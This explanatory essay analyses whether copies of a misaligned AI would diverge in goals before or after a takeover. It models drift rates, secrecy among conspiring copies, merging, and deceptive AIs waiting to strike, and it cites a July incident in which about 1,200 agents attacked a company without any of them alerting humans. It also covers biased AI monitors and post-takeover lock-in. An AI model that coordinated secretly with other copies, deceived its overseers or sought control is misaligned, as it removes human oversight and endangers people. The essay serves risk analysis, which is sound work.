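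## Would copies diverge before a takeover, or only afterwards?

Whether copies could stay united throughout a takeover depends on how much they learn separately during it, how often that learning changes a copy's goals, and how many copies can change before the plan fails. Nobody has measured how often copies' goals change, so the example below uses three invented rates, the highest a hundred times the lowest.

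### How many copies would have changed?

Suppose copies turn against a shared plan at a constant rate $r$ per month of separate learning. The share that has turned against it after $x$ months is $1 - e^{-rx}$, as in the earlier example of rare sudden changes.

| Rate of change (illustration) | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per month | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
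| 1% per month | 1% | 11% | 70% |
| 10% per month | 9.5% | 70% | Nearly all |

The number of copies that change depends only on the rate multiplied by the time, so a year at 10% changes as many copies as a decade at 1%. A month here means a month of experience at human speed that the other copies don't get. A copy that worked 30 times as fast as a human and shared nothing would go through 120 such months in four calendar months.

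A plan that needs only a majority of the copies would still have enough unchanged copies in most of the cases in this table. Half the copies have changed after about 58 years at the lowest rate, six years at the middle rate and seven months at the highest. If the plan needs 90% of the copies, the limit falls to nearly nine years at the lowest rate, ten months at the middle rate and one month at the highest.

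However, counting how many copies hold each goal can mislead, because some copies may matter far more than others. In the July incident, Wijk and colleagues estimate that one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others. The attack weakened considerably once all the coordinators they had identified stopped running, though a lack of useful results also contributed. A change of goals in a few such copies could disrupt a plan that a large majority still supported.

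A plan that depends on secrecy does much worse. If there are 100,000 copies and, as before, one in a thousand of those that turn exposes the plan, it has a 90% chance of still being secret after one month at the lowest rate, and a 30% chance after twelve. At the middle rate, the chance is 37% after one month and practically zero after twelve. At the highest rate, the plan would almost certainly come out in the first month.

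None of the about 1,200 agents in July told a human, but this is only weak evidence that a larger group could keep a secret. If agents decide independently, the result is consistent with as many as one in 400 being willing to tell, which would mean 250 informers among 100,000 copies.

These figures are rough, because a copy whose goals have changed may still gain by supporting the plan, and the rate at which goals change may vary.

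### Four cases

The table applies these figures to four possible takeovers. It assumes that fast copies work at 30 times human speed.

| Case | Required duration | Separate learning per copy | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover within months; copies pool what they learn | About 4 months | About 1 month between daily updates | Almost none while they wait in secret; a large minority once they act | The copies probably stay united, though their goals may change together |
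| Copies learn separately in different jobs | 1–3 years | 1–3 years at human speed, 30–90 years for fast copies | The same | Uncertain; the best chance for divergence to prevent a takeover |
| AI has taken control but depends on human labour | About 10 more years | 10 years at human speed, 300 for fast copies, much less if they pool | Fairly high, as long as no faction sides with people | A split is likely unless the copies work to prevent it |
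| Centuries after a successful takeover | Already over | Centuries or more | Unlimited, as far as human control is concerned | Divergence comes too late to help people |

#### Months, with pooled learning

Suppose that every night the company merges what the copies have learned and updates every copy, including its memories, with the result. Each fast copy then gets a month of separate experience between updates. Even if 10% of the copies drift per month, more than 90% still share their goals at any moment, and the update removes the differences. If a new goal survives the merging, every copy gets it, so their goals drift without diverging.

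Daily merging does less for secrecy, because it can't undo a warning that a copy has already given. Over four months, each copy still does 120 months of separate learning in total, even though the updates keep erasing the differences. If the risk of turning is constant, merging hardly reduces the number of copies that turn at some point. But copies seem unlikely to turn right after an update has made them identical again. If the risk starts at zero after each update and rises in proportion to separate learning, daily merging cuts the expected number of times a copy turns by a factor of 120. So frequent merging could also protect a secret plan if copies turn because of differences that build up slowly, but it would do little if a single upsetting experience can turn them.

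When it first becomes practical for copies to learn separately, companies may not yet be able to merge what they learn. *A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) describes AI systems that judge their own work and update their own weights. Its author wrote the scenario in a day and doesn't consider it an accurate forecast. In the story, merging two of these systems in 2028 produces one that is mediocre at all the new skills, so employees and teams generally keep their own specialised AI. By January 2029, the systems can merge their skills efficiently if they do so fairly regularly. In a world like this, the first merger would have to combine systems that had already been learning separately for a year or so.

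#### One to three years in different jobs

If copies run at human speed and 1% of them change goals each month, 11% will have changed after one year and 30% after three. Most copies would still have their original goals, but they probably couldn't keep a secret. Among fast copies that share nothing, 30% change after one year and 66% after three, even at the lowest rate. Whether copies diverge before a takeover therefore depends more on their speed and the rate of change than on whether the takeover takes one year or three.

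This case assumes that nobody replaces the copies in the meantime, or that each successor inherits its predecessor's notes. Secrecy would be easier if copies with the same job shared updates, because there would be fewer independent groups.

Divergence before a takeover could plausibly prevent it, because people could still respond to a warning. But nobody could rely on this, because if most jobs rewarded the same bad habits, copies that had never communicated might still end up on the same side.

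#### A decade of dependence on human labour

Once AI systems openly hold power, they no longer need to stay silent, but they have to prevent any faction from making a deal with humans that would make the others lose control. A group with many internal disagreements could still prevent such deals, as human governments do.

If copies' goals change at a rate of 1% per month, 70% of copies will have changed after ten years at human speed. The original group could still be the largest, because the changed copies might not agree with one another. If they were spread evenly over ten new goals, each new faction would have 7% of the copies, compared with 30% for the original group.

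Copies in power could also manage their own learning. Before a takeover, a company decides when to merge, reset or replace them, for commercial reasons. Afterwards, the copies could keep the original snapshot, compare themselves with it and replace any that had strayed. A forecast that extends the rate of change from before the takeover would not account for this. But the copies would also have more to disagree about once they had power to divide, and if Timothy Lee is right about robots, they would have to manage those disagreements for several decades.

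### When divergence helps people and when it doesn't

If the copies want to take over from the start, divergence makes it harder for them to act together and may force some of them to act too early. Hubinger made this argument in the discussion under *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, his 2020 essay predicting that AI systems would be similarly aligned. A deceptive AI that isn't yet strong enough to take over would rather wait. But it may have to risk an early attempt if another deceptive AI with different goals could act first, or if its company might replace it with such an AI. If the attempt fails, people get a warning. If all the deceptive systems share the same goals, they can wait for the best moment and act at the same time.

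Shah doubted that shared goals would remove most warnings, because AI systems could do harm by deception long before they could take over. His example was an AI that tricks the head of a company into handing over all the company's money. Another commenter replied that a patient AI wouldn't do this, because the company would try to get its money back and shut the AI down. The commenter added that AI might learn to deceive people and judge its own chances before it was able to take over, so its first attempt might succeed. But the commenter conceded that an AI with a short-term goal might not care what happened to it later.

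The July incident supports Shah. Most of the agents had the same goal, yet they attacked another company when they had no prospect of taking over anything, because waiting would not have earned them a passing score. So copies that share a goal can still give people a warning if that goal is short-term. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident might be the last major warning people get.

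A warning protects people only if they act on it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a united group would wait until it had a 60% chance of success. Five rival factions can't wait, and each has a 20% chance. If people shut down all the copies after the first failed attempt, the total risk is 20%. If people do nothing and all five factions try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$,

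which is higher than for the united group.

#### Copies that start out harmless

If the copies start out aligned, divergence gives a dangerous goal more opportunities to appear. Suppose each separate learner has a one in 100,000 chance per month of acquiring such a goal. If all 100,000 copies learn as one system, they have that same one in 100,000 chance of all acquiring it together. If they learn separately, the chance that at least one acquires it is 63% each month. An average of one copy per month changes in both arrangements, but pooling replaces frequent changes to single copies with a very rare change to all of them.

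A single dangerous copy among 100,000 harmless ones might not achieve much unless its goal spreads. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes this spread as the most plausible way for AI to become consistently hostile in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current systems. A model that was hostile from the start would have to hide its hostility through most of its training and testing, but a goal that arises only in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious real task, might never appear in tests. Of the five companies whose reports the post reviews, only Anthropic discussed this danger, in its report on Claude Mythos.

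Differences between copies can also make harmful ones easier to catch. In *A continual learning misalignment story*, by mid-2029 the AI researchers' work is so specialised that only their copies can follow it. The company therefore uses copies as monitors, and these are biased towards helping the systems they watch. Earlier versions still had a drive not to behave badly and would probably have reported bad behaviour, but they no longer understand the work. A company might therefore want monitors that have learned the same skills but not the same values, which is hard to arrange if both come from the same experience.

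Whether people should encourage copies to diverge depends on whether the copies are already conspiring, which people may not know. Separate memories, different training and varied monitors would weaken an existing conspiracy. If the copies were harmless, the same measures would create more chances for a conspiracy to begin, but would also make it harder for a bad goal to reach every copy.

### Why wouldn't a split give people back control?

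If the copies took over and only then fell out, their fighting would not by itself put people in charge of the weapons, factories or data centres. Each faction would still want to keep what it held, and if one won, an AI would still be in control. Similarly, the American Revolution split the British Empire but didn't give Native Americans their land back.

People could gain from the split if they still had something that a faction needed, such as their labour. In return, they might demand control of some computing power, or weapons to enforce the bargain later. They would also gain if a faction that wanted people to govern themselves won, or at least avoided defeat. Without bargaining power or an ally, people would mostly be bystanders, and a war could destroy the power stations and farms that keep them alive.

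This also limits how much large differences between AI factions should reassure people. A thousand factions might disagree about nearly everything else and still share the preference that matters most to people, which is that people not be able to switch them off.

### Could AI keep its goals for centuries?

After a takeover, divergence would still affect how the AI systems use their power, and therefore how any surviving people live. It might continue for centuries, depending partly on whether the AI systems could prevent it.

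In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, institutions run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They do not argue that this will happen.

Their argument begins with storage. The authors of the Bible wrote down their views, but nobody can ask them about a technology they never imagined. An institution could instead store a whole mind that understands its goal, and start it up whenever a new question arose. Several copies of this mind, kept in different places, would protect it from accidents. If each of $n$ copies of a piece of data is damaged independently with probability $q$, the chance that a majority is damaged is

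$P = \displaystyle\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$.

With $q = 0.1$, this is 10% for one copy, 2.8% for three and 0.03% for eleven. An institution that regularly compared the copies and repaired the damaged ones could keep the data intact almost indefinitely. Computers can protect calculations similarly, by doing each part several times. Finnveden and colleagues note that the extra hardware this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Doing a trillion operations at the same error rate would need about twice as much extra hardware as doing a million.

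Keeping the data intact doesn't guarantee stable goals, because a mind can change while its hardware works perfectly. An AI that runs an institution has to learn about the world, and its values may be mixed up with the habits and concepts that learning changes. Finnveden and colleagues think this might be very rare, but they propose several defences in case it isn't:

- For important decisions, the institution starts fresh copies of the original mind and tells them only what they need to know. It gives them the evidence in different orders, to see whether their answers depend on it.
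- Copies that need years of experience work under supervisors that have seen less and are therefore less likely to have changed.
- Many copies with slightly different backgrounds vote, so that random changes cancel out.
- If some argument keeps changing the copies' values, the institution stops exposing them to it. A very cautious institution could halt all progress in philosophy, or even in technology.

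A vote among the copies can remove the changes peculiar to each copy, $d_i(t)$, but not the shared change, $s(t)$. If 70% of the copies had drifted to the same new goal, a vote would confirm that goal. Comparing the copies with a fresh copy of the original would reveal the shared change, which makes resets the more important safeguard. Resets also work against fast drift. Even at a drift rate of 10% per month, only about 2% of copies would have changed at any time if the institution reset every copy after a week of separate learning.

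Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about defending a dominant institution against its enemies. They are less sure that the institution's AI systems would stay loyal, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could survive that long without any progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it didn't meet aliens.

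#### Competition, decay and chance

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that digital minds would have such stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to the philosopher Will MacAskill, he points out that immortality doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last forever in principle, but in practice programmers keep changing it and it decays. He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AI will keep its values in a separate part that stays the same while the rest learns.

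Some historical evidence supports his view. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Death is therefore a small part of why regimes end. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove most of the other causes too, for example if loyal AI systems replaced human soldiers and officials who might rebel.

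Hanson also expects competition to keep shaping values. In a discussion reported in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, his most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances. He argues that farming forced people to accept hierarchy and obedience, and that as they became richer they partly returned to forager values, such as democracy and a love of travel. Competing AI factions might change in a similar way. A faction that spent much of its effort checking copies and avoiding new ideas could lose to one that took more risks and let its values change.

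Finnveden and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that competition matters only between rivals of roughly equal strength. If one institution already dominates the world, a new technology is unlikely to favour other values so strongly that a powerless group could overthrow that institution. Hanson partly agrees and warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition could also freeze values. He mainly doubts that one power would become that strong, and even if it did, he thinks it would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

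A takeover by copies of one model would create the kind of dominant power that Hanson thinks unlikely, so his argument from competition would lose much of its force. It would lose less if copies from several companies took over together and none could control the rest. His argument about decay applies in both cases.

The case for stability also has to be adjusted to apply to a takeover. Finnveden and colleagues assume that someone has learned to give AI the intended goals, and they say they don't consider what would happen after misaligned AI took control. The copies in power might have goals that are inconsistent or that they don't fully understand, and such goals could change a great deal in the first centuries of reflection. If each copy cared mainly about itself, preserving their goals perfectly would also preserve their conflicts. But unlike human founders, the copies could store themselves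 exactly as they were. They would need to work out how to pass their goals to a different kind of mind only if they wanted better successors.

The AI copies also wouldn't need perfect stability at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last for centuries. Divergence in the early years would have lasting effects, because it would determine which goals the later safeguards protected.

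Clymer and colleagues compare powerful AI agents to citizens of an authoritarian country. Each citizen becomes a rebel once a decade on average, but the regime spends 10% of the country's income on finding rebels, using brain scans and staged uprisings as traps. That rate is close to the middle row of the table above, and without policing, 63% of citizens would have rebelled within ten years. Clymer and colleagues suggest that with policing the country might stay loyal, since many religions and ideologies have survived with much weaker defences. They were writing about developers controlling AI, but AI systems could use the same methods to control one another.

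"Centuries" of change might also pass quickly. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, argues that the number of events minds live through matters more than clock time. In his earlier book about brain emulations, which Finnveden and colleagues quote, a typical emulation may experience a thousand years in one calendar year. At that speed, AI systems would experience a century in about five weeks. Copies that took over in a few months could then begin to diverge seriously within weeks of taking over, long before people had rebuilt anything they could use to exploit the divergence.
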